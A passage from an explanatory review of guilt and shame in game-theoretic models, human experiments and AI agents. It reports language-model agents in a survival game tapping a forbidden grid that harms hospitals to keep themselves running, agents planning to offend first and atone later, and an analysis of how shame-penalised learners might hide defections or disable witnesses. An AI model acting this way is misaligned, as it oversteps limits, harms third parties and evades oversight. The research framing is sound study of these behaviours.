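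In the four-player game, suppose each contributor fines the free-rider 1 point. The free-rider still finishes with 22, more than the 20 it would get by contributing, so a selfish player would keep free-riding. But if s is 1, shame subtracts another 3, and free-riding is worth only 19. The player now does better by contributing, even though the fines alone are smaller than the gain from free-riding.

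The stronger the shame, the smaller the fine that deters free-riding:

| Shame per point of fine (s) | Total fine needed to deter a free-rider |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than 5 |
| 0.5 | More than 3.3 |
| 1 | More than 2.5 |
| 2 | More than 1.7 |
| 4 | More than 1 |

Shame makes enforcement cheaper because smaller fines usually cost less to impose. It has no effect if nobody punishes, because s then multiplies a fine of zero. Reciprocity can give players a reason to punish. If a is 0.1 and r is 0.05, and one player contributes 10 tokens less than the norm, the other player weights that free-rider's payoff at 0.1 − 0.05 × 10, or −0.4. The other player then gains 0.4 in utility for each point the free-rider loses, and will impose a fine if doing so costs less than 0.4 per point.

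Punishment can also backfire if the offender retaliates. In laboratory games that let people punish each other over several rounds, even those who had acted unkindly felt angry when punished. People who felt intense anger were more likely to retaliate, and the resulting feuds destroyed a lot of the players' earnings. People who felt shame or guilt were more likely to accept the punishment and cooperate afterwards. A model in which shame only magnifies fines leaves out this benefit.

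Bowles and Gintis find that reciprocity, shame and guilt increase cooperation in a group, both in a mathematical analysis and in an agent-based simulation. They also present evidence that such emotions play a role in people's behaviour in public goods games.

### Could shame evolve?

In the example above, the shame-prone player contributes and gets 20, while a shameless free-rider gets 22 after paying its fines. Shame therefore needs some compensating advantage to spread by evolution.

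Bowles and Gintis compare shame and similar emotions to pain, which makes an animal avoid injury without calculating the consequences. They argue that these emotions succeeded in the long term because they benefit both individuals and groups.

A small extension of the example shows how shame could benefit an individual. Suppose the group fines players 3 for a first offence and 6 for each later one, and newcomers don't know this. A shame-prone newcomer free-rides once, gets 22, and then contributes for nine rounds at 20 each, finishing with 202. A shameless newcomer that free-rides every round gets 22 once and 19 nine times, finishing with 193. But a shameless player that foresaw the larger fines would also start contributing and would do just as well. Shame therefore gives an individual an advantage here only over players that learn slowly or care too little about the future.

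The group benefit is easier to see, since a group of four contributors earns 80 points per round, compared with 40 for four free-riders. But this can favour the evolution of shame only if success depends on how groups do against each other as well as on how individuals do within them.

Gintis (2004), in *The genetic side of gene-culture coevolution*, models the capacity to internalise norms, which means following them because of internal sanctions such as shame, guilt and loss of self-esteem. In the model, a single gene controls this capacity. If the norm improves its followers' fitness, the gene is evolutionarily stable under plausible patterns of upbringing, so individuals without it cannot spread once it is common. Since this result covers norms that benefit the individual who follows them, it does not by itself explain shame that enforces a sacrifice for others.

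### Which beliefs lead to shame

*Coping with shame and sense of guilt* (Turrini, Meyer and Castelfranchi, 2009) defines both emotions in a formal logic that describes what agents believe, what they have done and which situations break a norm. Agents take their norms from "significant others", whom they depend on or care about and whose standards they want to meet.

An agent feels guilty towards another agent when it believes four things:

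- the other agent is a significant other;
- the present situation violates that agent's standards;
- its own action led to this situation;
- by not acting, it could have avoided the violation.

In shame, the last belief is instead that the violation would have occurred even if the agent had refrained, so the agent sees itself as inadequate, not harmful. Turrini and colleagues repeat the psychologist Maria Miceli's comparison, in which an ashamed person sees themselves as a dull knife and a guilty person as a sharp one.

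They also set out informally what happens when an agent and its significant others disagree about a norm:

| | Could have avoided it | Could not have avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and others both accept the norm | Guilt | Shame |
| Only the agent accepts it | Guilt towards itself | Shame towards itself |
| Only the others accept it | Pride or loneliness | Pride or loneliness |
| Nobody accepts it | Indifference | Indifference |

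This definition of shame differs from the one in the public goods game. An agent that exploits a cooperator could always have cooperated, so it would feel guilt but never shame, even if the whole population saw and punished it. An agent would feel shame if it wanted to clean the river in Cleanup but could not. The definition also depends only on the agent's beliefs, so no one needs to have observed the failure.

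If an agent's beliefs are consistent, it cannot feel both emotions towards the same agent about the same action. Guilt can also be collective. If two agents could have stopped a flood only by closing a gate together, the pair can be guilty even though neither agent is individually guilty, because neither could have stopped the flood alone.

### Ways of coping

Turrini and colleagues then describe how agents get rid of these emotions. The strategy depends on whether the agent has high or low self-esteem:

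| | Response to guilt | Response to shame |
|---|---|---|
| High self-esteem | Stops caring about the other's judgement, or decides that the outcome was acceptable | Stops caring about the other's judgement |
| Low self-esteem | Comes to believe that it could not have avoided the outcome, and may try to repair the harm | Comes to believe that it was not incapable after all |

Only repair helps the victim. The other strategies change what the agent believes or whose opinion it cares about. An agent can also replace one judge with another, such as a critic with someone more tolerant. Dropping a single critic may not be enough, because the act still counts as a violation if any of the agent's remaining significant others disapproves.

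Taken literally, the rules could keep an agent with low self-esteem alternating between guilt and shame until it did something other than make excuses. If the agent feels guilty and then comes to believe that it could not have avoided the outcome, it meets the condition for shame. If it then decides that it could have, it meets the condition for guilt again.

According to Turrini and colleagues, an ashamed person aims to reduce exposure. Their running example is Bill Clinton's initial denial of his affair with Monica Lewinsky, and they remark that keeping the public ignorant or uninterested would have spared him exposure. But their formal rules cover only changes to the agent's own beliefs and its choice of significant others, not hiding evidence or misleading others. The paper proves properties of its definitions but runs no agents, so it doesn't show which strategy an agent would adopt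 if it could choose freely.

### Harm, responsibility and compensation in people

Researchers in Beijing tested whether different features of an offence lead to guilt and shame. They recruited 49 students and analysed 42 of them.

In each round of the experiment, one participant and three actors played "deciders", who each judged whether a picture contained more or fewer than 20 dots. If any of them was wrong, a fifth person was supposed to receive an electric shock. The picture always contained exactly 20 dots, the researchers fixed the feedback in advance, and the fifth person did not exist.

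In 64 rounds, the participant learned that they had made a mistake. The researchers varied the harm by using four levels of shock. They varied responsibility by telling the participant that three, two, one or none of the other deciders had also been wrong. The participant then divided 10 tokens, worth half a yuan each, between themselves and the victim. After the game, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much guilt and shame they had felt in each of the 16 combinations of harm and responsibility.

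| Change | Effect on guilt rating | Effect on shame rating |
|---|---|---|
| One more level of harm | +0.74 | +0.23 |
| One more level of responsibility | +0.57 | +0.93 |

Harm had about three times as much effect on guilt as on shame, while responsibility had more effect on shame than on guilt. Both differences were statistically significant. Guilt also led to more compensation than shame did. Each extra point of guilt was associated with 0.22 more tokens for the victim, compared with 0.10 for each point of shame, although average guilt and shame were about equally strong.

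Both emotions rose with both causes, which is hard to reconcile with a logic that makes guilt and shame incompatible. Greater responsibility increased shame most, while Turrini and colleagues associate responsibility with guilt. The conflict may come partly from what "responsibility" meant in this experiment. A participant with full responsibility was also the only one of the four deciders to get the answer wrong, which could make them feel incompetent. Participants also gave their ratings from memory after deciding how much to give, so the ratings could reflect those decisions.

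A formula that divides the harm by the number of people at fault fitted the participants' choices better than one that multiplies harm by responsibility. Under the first formula, a level 4 shock with four people at fault counts the same as a level 1 shock with one person at fault. This formula predicted the exact number of tokens in 31% of rounds, compared with 9% for random guessing. Designers could use it as a starting point for dividing a guilt or shame penalty among several offenders, but in a large group it would leave each free-rider with very little guilt.

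Brain scans showed a similar pattern. As the harm per person at fault increased, activity fell in the striatum, which helps compute value, and in the posterior insula, which earlier studies connect with inequity aversion. This is only indirect evidence that guilt or shame involves a dislike of inequality. The insula has many functions, and the participants were always better off than the person who received the shock, so the experiment could not separate the effects of causing harm from those of being better off.

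### Guilt, shame and being observed

Bracht and Regner tested whether people prone to guilt or shame are more cooperative. A week before the experiment, 384 students in Jena filled in a questionnaire about how they would react to various misdeeds. They then played the trust game from *Promises and Partnership*, in which player B can either take 14 and leave A with nothing, or take 10 and roll a die that usually gives A 12.

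If A gets nothing, A can't normally tell whether B took the money or the die roll failed. In half the treatments, Bracht and Regner removed this uncertainty by telling A what B had chosen. If people try to avoid shame, B should roll more often in these treatments, especially if B is prone to shame.

The simple shame formula given above shows how much difference observation could make. Not rolling earns B an extra 4, so B rolls only if the increase in A's suspicion, multiplied by s, is greater than 4. Without being told, A has to infer B's choice from the outcome:

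| How likely A thought B was to roll | How likely A thinks it is that B took the money, if A gets nothing | Shame (s) needed if A isn't told | Shame needed if A is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 4.9 | 4 |
| 50% | 86% | 5.6 | 4 |
| 90% | 40% | 12 | 4 |

A trusted B can hide behind bad luck most easily, so it takes the strongest shame to keep a trusted B honest in private.

Observation increased cooperation by about 10%, but proneness to shame did not predict who cooperated, even when A learned what B had done. Proneness to guilt predicted cooperation in both conditions. The most informative questions were about how bad people would feel about their own misbehaviour.

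These results don't rule out that shame played a part. Participants who reported more guilt right after choosing also reported more shame, and seemed unable to tell the two apart. Bracht and Regner suggest that "guilt from blame", the dislike of being thought to have let someone down on purpose, could explain the effect of observation. They also suggest that an anonymous laboratory game may threaten people's self-image too little to make them ashamed.

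In an experiment by Tadelis, people cooperated more when their partner would learn what they had done, but announcing it to everyone in the laboratory had no further effect. This result is useful for deciding how large an audience an artificial agent would need.

PsyPost's *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt not shame motivates generosity* describes a much broader experiment by Catherine Molho and colleagues, in which participants decided how to share money. Its results are consistent with those from Jena and Beijing.

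*The "shoulds" and "should nots" of moral emotions* reports that shame is connected more with prohibitions, and guilt more with positive duties. If the same were true of artificial agents, shame might work better in Harvest, where agents have to avoid taking too many apples, than in Cleanup, where they have to do some work. Nobody appears to have compared the two emotions in these games.

### Hiding instead of cooperating

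An agent can reduce a shame penalty by behaving better or by hiding what it does. Suppose an agent in the running example is playing against a cooperator, who always notices an open defection. The agent can give up 1 unit of payoff to hide its move, which reduces the chance of discovery to 10%.

| Shame penalty if discovered | Cooperate | Defect openly | Defect and hide it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
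| 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 | Defect openly |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3.9 | Defect openly |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3.6 | Defect and hide it |
| 8 | 3 | −3 | 3.2 | Defect and hide it |
| 12 | 3 | −7 | 2.8 | Cooperate |

If hiding were impossible, any shame penalty above 2 would make the agent cooperate. In this example, where hiding is possible but can fail, the penalty has to be above 10, and a moderate penalty only makes the agent hide its defection. If hiding always worked and lowered the agent's payoff by less than 2, no shame penalty would make it cooperate. A guilt penalty of 2.5 makes cooperation the best choice whether or not the agent can hide, because it applies to the act of defecting itself.

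A reinforcement learner wouldn't need a concept of deception to learn to hide its defections. Because only the defections that others see would bring a penalty, the agent would gradually defect more often out of sight. In Cleanup and Harvest, where agents see only a 15-by-15 window, a shame-prone agent might learn to take the last apples when no other agent was close enough to see it. Depending on what the game allowed, it could also learn to disable witnesses or seek out more lenient partners, much as Turrini and colleagues' agents replace their critics.

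The evidence for this risk comes mainly from people. *A Comparison of the Social-Adaptive Perspective and Functionalist Perspective* argues that shame often leads people to follow norms in front of those who know what they did, because this can restore their reputation. Without such an audience, they are more likely to hide or leave. If artificial agents respond the same way, a designer could make hiding less attractive by letting an agent reduce its shame by cooperating later where its critics can see it.

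There is much less evidence from artificial agents. Shen's shame-driven agents avoid their victims only because Shen programmed them to. Turrini and colleagues describe a wish to reduce exposure but don't simulate it. Bowles and Gintis's main result is about how much agents cooperate, not whether they hide. None of these models shows whether an agent that learns from a shame penalty would start to hide without being programmed to.

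An experiment could test this by giving agents a shame penalty and some places where others cannot see them, then comparing how often they defect when seen and unseen. The experimenters would have to count defections from the game's records, because if they counted only those other agents noticed, an agent that had learned to hide would look as if it had learned to cooperate.

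## Setting the strength of guilt from human data

Designers set the strength of most of the guilt penalties described so far by hand, including Hughes and colleagues' inequity weights and Nguyen and colleagues' sensitivity of 200. Mehta and Shah instead tried to calculate the weight from measurements of people, then checked whether agents with that weight made choices similar to people's.

### From happiness ratings to a weight

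The measurements come from an experiment reported in *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* (Gädeke, Willems and colleagues, 2026). Participants repeatedly chose between a safe payoff and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes. In Solo trials, they chose only for themselves. In Social trials, they chose for themselves and a partner, and in Partner trials, the partner chose for both. The lottery ran separately for each player, so one could win while the other lost. Every two trials, participants rated their happiness on a 100-point scale.

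Mehta and Shah used the records of 40 people who did this task in a brain scanner. For each interval between two ratings, they counted how often each type of outcome occurred, such as a bad result for the partner after the participant's own choice. They then estimated the effect of each type with a linear regression:

change in happiness = constant + Σ (effect of outcome type × number of occurrences) + individual difference + error

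They defined the guilt weight w as the difference between two of these effects:

w = effect of the partner's bad outcome when the partner chose − effect of the partner's bad outcome when the participant chose

If a partner's bad outcome lowers the participant's happiness by 2 points when the partner chose and by 3 points when the participant chose, then w is −2 − (−3), or 1. The subtraction is meant to remove the sympathy people feel for an unlucky partner regardless of who chose. Mehta and Shah estimated w at 1.118.

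### The penalty in the lottery game

In the simulation, two agents take turns to decide for both of them over 20 rounds. If the decider picks the lottery, its reward is

(own payoff − w × shortfall) / 30

where the shortfall is how far the partner's payoff falls below the lottery's average. Dividing by 30 only changes the scale. The formula resembles guilt aversion, with the lottery's average taking the place of what the partner expected.

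Suppose the lottery pays 30 or 0. Its average is 15, and each outcome is 15 away from that average, a distance that Mehta and Shah call the half-spread. The partner gets 0 half the time, which is a shortfall of 15, so the expected penalty is 7.5 × w. The table shows what a decider should do if the safe option pays 10:

| Guilt weight (w) | Expected penalty | Value of the lottery to the decider | Better choice |
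|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 | Lottery |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 11.25 | Lottery |
| 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 | Safe |
| 1.118 | 8.4 | 6.6 | Safe |

When the guilty decider chooses the safe option, both players receive 10 instead of an average of 15. They face the same options and the same odds, so the decider cannot gain at the partner's expense by choosing the lottery, and the game is not a social dilemma. Mehta and Shah treat safe choices as prosocial, but in this example a safe choice is prosocial only if the partner prefers a certain 10 to an even chance of 30 or nothing.

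### Four weights compared

Mehta and Shah trained a pair of agents at each of four weights, using the PPO learning algorithm with identical settings. Each pair trained for 20,000 episodes and then played 1,000 test episodes. Social welfare is the pair's total return per episode, and inequality is the difference between the two agents' returns.

| Guilt weight | Share of safe choices | Social welfare | Inequality |
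|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 0.101 | 22.7 | 2.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 20.4 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 0.398 | 20.1 | 1.78 |
| 1.118 (from human data) | 0.459 | 18.4 | 1.55 |
| People in Social trials | 0.484 | – | – |

The agents whose weight was set from human data came closest to the human rate of safe choices. Mehta and Shah conclude that human data can constrain the size of a social penalty better than common default values do.

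Inequality fell as the weight rose, as expected, because the safe option pays both players the same. Welfare also fell, though part of that drop may come from how Mehta and Shah measured it. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 added only about one safe choice per episode. With a half-spread of 15, a decider with a weight of 0.5 should switch to the safe option only when the lottery's average advantage is below 3.75 per player, so each switch should lower the pair's scaled payoffs by at most 0.25.

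Reported welfare instead fell by 2.3, close to the average guilt penalty of 2.1 per episode. This suggests that the penalty has already been subtracted from the welfare figures. Adding it back gives 22.7, 22.5, 23.2 and 21.3, in the order of the table. With this correction, only the agents with the weight from human data earned clearly less than the selfish ones, by about 6%.

### How uncertain the weight is

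The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −13 to 16. A negative value would reward an agent for its partner's bad luck. The p-value is 0.44, so if responsibility had no effect on happiness, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this high 44% of the time.

Mehta and Shah also report a standardised effect size of 0.214, which they call small to moderate. If they calculated it across the 40 participants in the usual way, the p-value should be about 0.09. They don't explain the discrepancy.

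The estimated weight is so uncertain that the agents' close match to human behaviour is probably luck. Between weights of 0.5 and 1, the share of safe choices rose by about 0.05 for every 0.1 added to the weight. If the share kept rising at that pace, only weights between about 1.12 and 1.22 would produce a match this close. An estimate with a standard error of 7.39 would fall in that range less than 1% of the time, even if the true weight were in the middle of it.

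The weight is also in the wrong units. It measures points of happiness per bad outcome, but the formula multiplies it by an amount of money. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100, the same feelings would have produced a weight of about 0.11, and the agents would have behaved almost selfishly. The regression also counts every bad outcome equally, however much money the partner missed out on, while the agents' penalty grows with the shortfall.

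Mehta and Shah set the weight using only the records of choices, outcomes and happiness ratings, without any brain data. Their paper's subtitle is "Neurally Grounded Reward Shaping", and the connection with the brain comes from Gädeke and colleagues, who had found activity related to the same comparison in the left anterior insula, a region that earlier studies associate with guilt.

Mehta and Shah acknowledge several of these limits. They describe the weight as a prior, a starting assumption about the size of the penalty, rather than a confirmed effect. They note that the brain measurements remain unused and that their game leaves out communication and delayed consequences. They also restrict their claim to simulations that closely match the human task.

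### Why matching one rate is a weak test

An agent that tossed a coin would choose the safe option half the time, which is closer to the human rate of 0.484 than the guilty agents' 0.459. Mehta and Shah measure the match with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is 0.0012 for the guilty agents and would be about 0.0005 for the coin-tosser. With only two options, it depends entirely on the rates of safe choices, so it adds no evidence of a match beyond the rates themselves.

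People in the experiment picked the lottery more often as its average payoff rose relative to the safe option, so they were not choosing at random. A more demanding test would compare people and agents on the same lotteries, to see whether they take the same risks as well as the same number of risks.

Guilt may not be needed to explain the human rate. Based on the amounts Gädeke and colleagues list, the safe option had the higher average payoff in 40% of trials, the lottery did in 50%, and the two were equal in 10%. Someone who cared only about their own average payoff would therefore choose the safe option between 40% and 50% of the time, depending on how they broke ties.

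The selfish agents chose the safe payoff only 10% of the time. Either they faced more attractive lotteries than people did, or they had not learned to choose well. Mehta and Shah drew the safe payoffs and the lottery averages separately from the human data, but in many of the human trials the lottery amount was a multiple of the safe one. Some of the guilt penalty may therefore have made up for a difference between the two tasks, and Mehta and Shah say this kind of mismatch would undermine their claim.

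They also trained only one pair of agents at each weight, from a single random seed. The 1,000 test episodes show how consistently that pair behaved, but not whether another pair trained with the same weight would behave the same way. The gap of 0.061 between weights of 1 and 1.118 could come from differences between training runs. Each run took about an hour on one processor, so they could have repeated the runs and tested many more weights without much computing.

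### What the human experiment found

Gädeke and colleagues ran the task with 40 people outside a scanner and another 44 inside one. Each participant first played a drawing game with their partner to create a bond, taking turns to draw blindfolded while the other gave directions. Participants believed that their partner made the choices in Partner trials, but an algorithm always chose the option with the higher average payoff.

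In both groups, a bad outcome for the partner lowered participants' happiness more when they had chosen the lottery themselves. The difference was significant (p = 0.0004 outside the scanner and 0.0045 inside) and appeared whether the participant had won or lost. After a good outcome for the partner, having chosen the lottery made no detectable difference to participants' happiness.

The data Mehta and Shah used therefore contain evidence of the effect, although their regression could not measure it precisely. One likely reason for the difference is that Gädeke and colleagues analysed the ratings that followed lottery outcomes, and first put everyone's ratings on a common scale. Mehta and Shah analysed raw changes in happiness, which vary more because people use the scale differently.

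Gädeke and colleagues also compared several models of how happiness changed from trial to trial. In the scanner group, a model with separate terms for being ahead of and behind the partner explained 41% of the variation on average. A model that instead used the partner's unexpected gains and losses, and who had caused them, explained 43%. Participants' own unexpected gains and losses affected their happiness more than their partner's did.

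Participants' choices barely reflected the effect on happiness. Those in the scanner chose the lottery equally often whether deciding for themselves or for two people (p = 0.82). Those outside it chose the lottery slightly more often when deciding for themselves, but Gädeke and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence of a difference. If people felt guilty afterwards but did not choose more cautiously to avoid it, a guilt weight based on their choices would be close to zero.

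It is also uncertain whether the feeling was guilt. Gädeke and colleagues never asked participants which emotion they felt, and acknowledge that it could have been empathy or a sense of failure. The response in the insula was small, and a peer reviewer objected that the analysis supporting it was partly circular. Gädeke and colleagues replied that they had defined the region from an independent anatomical map.

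### What a sound calibration would need

A designer first needs to express guilt in the same units as the agent's payoffs. The regressions of Gädeke and colleagues allow a rough conversion. In the scanner group, winning the lottery instead of losing it raised a participant's happiness by about 1 standard deviation. When the participant was responsible for the partner's outcome, the effect of that outcome on the participant's happiness was about 0.3 standard deviations larger.

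In a lottery that pays 30 or 0, winning is worth 30, so the effect of responsibility is worth about 9. Dividing that by the partner's shortfall of 15 gives a guilt weight of about 0.6. This is only an illustration, because the real lotteries varied in size, and happiness may not rise in proportion to money.

Even so, the difference between 0.6 and 1.118 could decide whether an agent cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a guilt-averse agent stops exploiting a trusting cooperator only if its weight is above 2/3, as shown earlier, so 1.118 is high enough but 0.6 is slightly too low.

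Choices would be a better basis for setting the guilt weight than happiness ratings, because they show how much people will give up to avoid harming someone. A researcher could use Solo trials to estimate how much risk people accept for themselves, then estimate guilt from how their choices change when a partner is affected. Agents without guilt should reproduce the Solo choices before anyone adds a guilt penalty. Otherwise, the guilt weight will also reflect ordinary caution or any flaws in the simulation.

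The task should also require participants to give something up to help their partner. The Beijing experiment, published as *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* (2025), comes closer to this because it relates participants' guilt ratings to the money they gave up for the victim.

Because the estimate is uncertain, researchers should train several groups of agents with guilt weights across the range the data allow, for example 0.3 to 0.9, and report how much the agents' behaviour varies. They should then test them in a game that was not used to set the weight, such as Cleanup, where they could compare the agents with people playing the same game.

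Even an accurate human weight might not be the best one for an artificial agent. It measures how strongly guilt affects the people in a particular experiment, which may be too weakly to prevent exploitation or, as in the lottery game, strongly enough to make everyone worse off. A designer who wants agents to behave like people should match the human weight, but one who wants them to cooperate still has to find out which weights produce cooperation.

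## Guilt and apology in language-model agents

Designers can model guilt without a numerical penalty in an agent built on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Language models learn to predict text from human writing, which includes many descriptions of how guilty people talk and act. A designer can therefore tell the agent that it feels guilty and see whether it behaves differently. These agents may also apologise even when no one has built guilt into them, which raises the question of whether they then act as their apologies suggest.

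### A survival game

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) put four agents running the same language model into a simulated world for 13 turns. Each agent uses one unit of power per turn and shuts down permanently if it runs out. Each turn, the agent reads a description of its situation and replies with its reasoning and one action.

Agents can get more power from a shared battery or a city grid. The battery gives between 0.5 and 5 units at a time, and drawing from it leaves less for the others. The grid gives 10 units each time and never runs out, but agents are told that it supplies hospitals and homes, and that tapping it is forbidden because it directly harms people. Agents can talk, invite one another to meet, and give each other power if both are at a discussion table. Moving to another place takes a whole turn.

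In the hardest version, each agent starts with 10 units and the battery holds 10. Mohammadi and Yavari calculate that an agent needs 12.5 units to survive, so all four can survive if each draws 2.5 from the battery. In the other versions, agents start with 15 or 30 units and can survive without drawing from the battery.

In the hardest version, sharing the battery is a social dilemma because each agent is safer if it takes more, but all four need equal shares. But tapping the grid harms people outside the game rather than the other agents, so the experiment mostly tests whether guilt reduces harm to third parties.

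Without any guilt, the 11 models tested differed widely in behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid, and only 45% of its agents survived the hardest version. Gemini 2.0 Flash tapped it 36 times per run, or on 69% of the agents' turns. Its agents together collected about 370 units, although the 10 units in the battery would have been enough.

### How the guilt works

Mohammadi and Yavari gave a guilt system to two of the worst offenders, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B. Both models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may respond differently. The system keeps two numbers for each agent, which Mohammadi and Yavari name after hormones. "Cortisol" stands for guilt and "endorphin" for satisfaction:

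C(t + 1) = max(0, C(t) − 1) + 10 × tapped

E(t + 1) = max(0, E(t) − 1) + 8 × shared + 5 × at table

Here "tapped" is 1 if the agent tapped the grid on turn t and 0 otherwise. "Shared" is 1 if it gave or received power, and "at table" is 1 if it was at the discussion table. Neither number can go above 10.

When cortisol passes a threshold, the program adds "I feel a strong sense of guilt" to the agent's description of its situation, followed by a sentence about an impulse to correct the mistake. When endorphin is high, the program adds a message about satisfaction and connection to the group.

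Mohammadi and Yavari do not state the threshold, but they chose the rate of decline so that guilt would last about three turns. After one tap, cortisol is 10, then 9, 8 and 7, which suggests a threshold of about 7. Cortisol cannot exceed 10, so a second tap only restarts the decline. Making amends does not lower cortisol, so it is in effect a timer for how long the agent sees the message.

An agent can also receive the satisfaction message without helping anyone. If it just stays at the discussion table, its endorphin rises to 5 and then to 9, which would exceed a threshold of 7.

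Neither number affects the agent's power, and the model does not learn from them. Guilt changes only what the agent reads, unlike in the reinforcement learners described earlier, where it changes the agent's reward for an action.

### Fewer offences and more talk

Each figure in the table is a per-run average from ten runs with four agents. The number before each arrow is without the guilt system, and the number after is with it.

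| Model and starting power | Taps of the forbidden grid | Messages and invitations | Gifts of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, 10 units | 36.0 → 8.2 | 0.2 → 10.9 | 0 → 2.3 |
| Gemini, 15 units | 34.3 → 6.5 | 0.6 → 12.3 | 0 → 2.7 |
| Gemini, 30 units | 24.7 → 4.8 | 3.1 → 11.8 | 0.4 → 3.6 |
| Qwen, 10 units | 31.3 → 6.9 | 3.4 → 16.2 | 0 → 0.6 |
| Qwen, 15 units | 27.6 → 5.7 | 4.4 → 18.0 | 0 → 0.6 |
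| Qwen, 30 units | 19.7 → 3.6 | 5.6 → 14.0 | 0 → 1.0 |

Taps fell by about 80% in every case, with almost no effect on survival. The reduction of "up to 54%" that Mohammadi and Yavari report is in percentage points. Gemini's agents went from tapping on 69% of their turns to about 15%, a relative fall of about 78%.

The paper's claim that cooperation rose by over 1,000% is misleading in the other direction. It rests on a score that rose from 0.2 to 10.94 for Gemini in the hardest version. The published figures match a score that adds the number of messages to the number of gifts per agent per turn. Gifts would then account for only 0.04 of the 10.94, and nearly all the increase would come from messages. Gemini's four agents together made two to four gifts per run, and Qwen's made at most one.

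Even with guilt, Gemini's agents collected about 92 units in the hardest version, when 10 would have been enough. In the easier versions they didn't need to tap the grid, but still did so five or six times per run.

The gifts also went to the wrong recipients. The victims are the people who lost power, and no action in the game can give it back to them. In one log, an agent tried to compensate for the harm it had caused by transferring power to the other agents, who had not suffered from it. The transfer failed because the agents were at the grid rather than at the discussion table.

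### A state or an instruction?

Mohammadi and Yavari say that agents discovered the apologies and gifts without explicit instruction. But the message mentions an impulse to put things right, and a model that is good at following instructions may treat that as an instruction.

Several variants bear on this question. One removed the satisfaction message and another removed the guilt message. A third replaced the changing variables with initial instructions telling agents that they would feel guilt and an urge to correct their mistake whenever they tapped the grid. A fourth added a permanent memory of each tap and the guilt that followed. The table shows taps per run.

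| Model and starting power | Both messages | Guilt only | Satisfaction only | Initial instruction | Both, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, 10 units | 8.2 | 8.8 | 33.1 | 8.5 | 5.7 |
| Gemini, 15 units | 6.5 | 7.3 | 29.5 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Gemini, 30 units | 4.8 | 6.8 | 21.7 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Qwen, 10 units | 6.9 | 8.9 | 20.3 | 20.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen, 15 units | 5.7 | 4.5 | 16.2 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
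| Qwen, 30 units | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

For Gemini, the guilt message produced most of the improvement. Without it, agents tapped the grid almost as often as they did with no system at all. Mohammadi and Yavari say this pattern held for both models in every version, but for Qwen with 30 units, the satisfaction message alone reduced taps from 19.7 to 4.3.

Mohammadi and Yavari also conclude that the initial instruction was far less effective than the full system. This is clearly true in only one of the six cases, Qwen with 10 units. In three others the two were about equal, and in both 30-unit versions the instruction did better. The instruction also led to more gifts in all six cases. Qwen's agents with 30 units made 19.4 gifts per run after the instruction and 1.0 with the full system.

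Some agents that had read the instruction planned to tap the grid first and make up for it later. Mohammadi and Yavari call this "transactional morality" and report that it never arose under the full system because agents felt guilt only after the act. But an agent that doesn't know it will feel guilty has no reason to avoid the first offence. The instruction provides a reason, which may be why it worked better when agents had plenty of power.

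Memory improved on the full system in every case, but the agents' own guilt cannot be the main explanation in one of them. Qwen's agents with 30 units and a memory tapped the grid 0.9 times per run, so on average at least three of the four never tapped it and therefore never received a guilt message or a guilty memory. Something else must have held them back, perhaps the satisfaction message or invitations from an agent that had tapped the grid.

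None of the variants separates guilt from a simple reminder, because removing the guilt message also removes the reminder that the agent has done something wrong. An experimenter could replace the message with a neutral one, such as "you tapped the forbidden grid", and show it for the same three turns. If taps fell just as much, the reminder would be enough to explain the drop. Showing the original message at random times would test whether its effect depends on following an offence.

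The results so far can be explained without an internal state in the model. The surrounding program stores the number that represents guilt, and for Gemini a fixed paragraph did about as well. The method can still be useful, since a designer who wants fewer offences may not care why the text works. But relying on text makes the result sensitive to wording, and Mohammadi and Yavari tested only one version of each message.

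### Apologies after an imposed outcome

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) examines apologies that language models choose to make, using four newer language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3. The Anh Han, a co-author, also worked on the models in which agents count their offences.

The experimenters told two copies of a model that they were playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and that a round had just ended in a particular way. The copies had not played that round. Each copy then went through these steps:

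1. It decided whether to apologise and gave a reason, such as remorse, repairing trust or politeness. If it apologised, it also wrote a message of up to 30 words.
2. It saw what the other copy had decided and written.
3. It chose whether to cooperate or defect in the next round, and the trial ended.

The payoffs were penalties, so lower numbers are better. The experimenters called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", and used three sets of penalties:

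| Outcome (your penalty, the other's) | Conventional | Mild | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |
| You exploit the other | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| The other exploits you | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Both defect | 6, 6 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |

Ufeoshi and colleagues collected 8,640 game records, with ten repetitions of every combination of conditions. In 480 of them, agents knew only the outcome of the latest round. In another 7,680, they also read the outcome of the round before and who had apologised in it. In the remaining 480, an agent that apologised could also compensate its partner.

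### Who apologised

If guilt caused the apologies, agents should apologise more often after exploiting a partner than after a partner exploited them. The table shows the difference between these two apology rates for agents that had read about the earlier round.

| Model | Apology rate after exploiting, minus rate after being the victim |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +97 percentage points |
| GPT-5.5 | +95 percentage points |
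| Claude Opus 4.8 | +14 percentage points |
| Mistral Large 3 | −11 percentage points |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting and rarely after cooperating. This matches the definition of guilt used here, although it does not show what produced the apologies. Mistral often apologised to partners that had exploited it, and did so in all 30 trials when it knew only the latest outcome.

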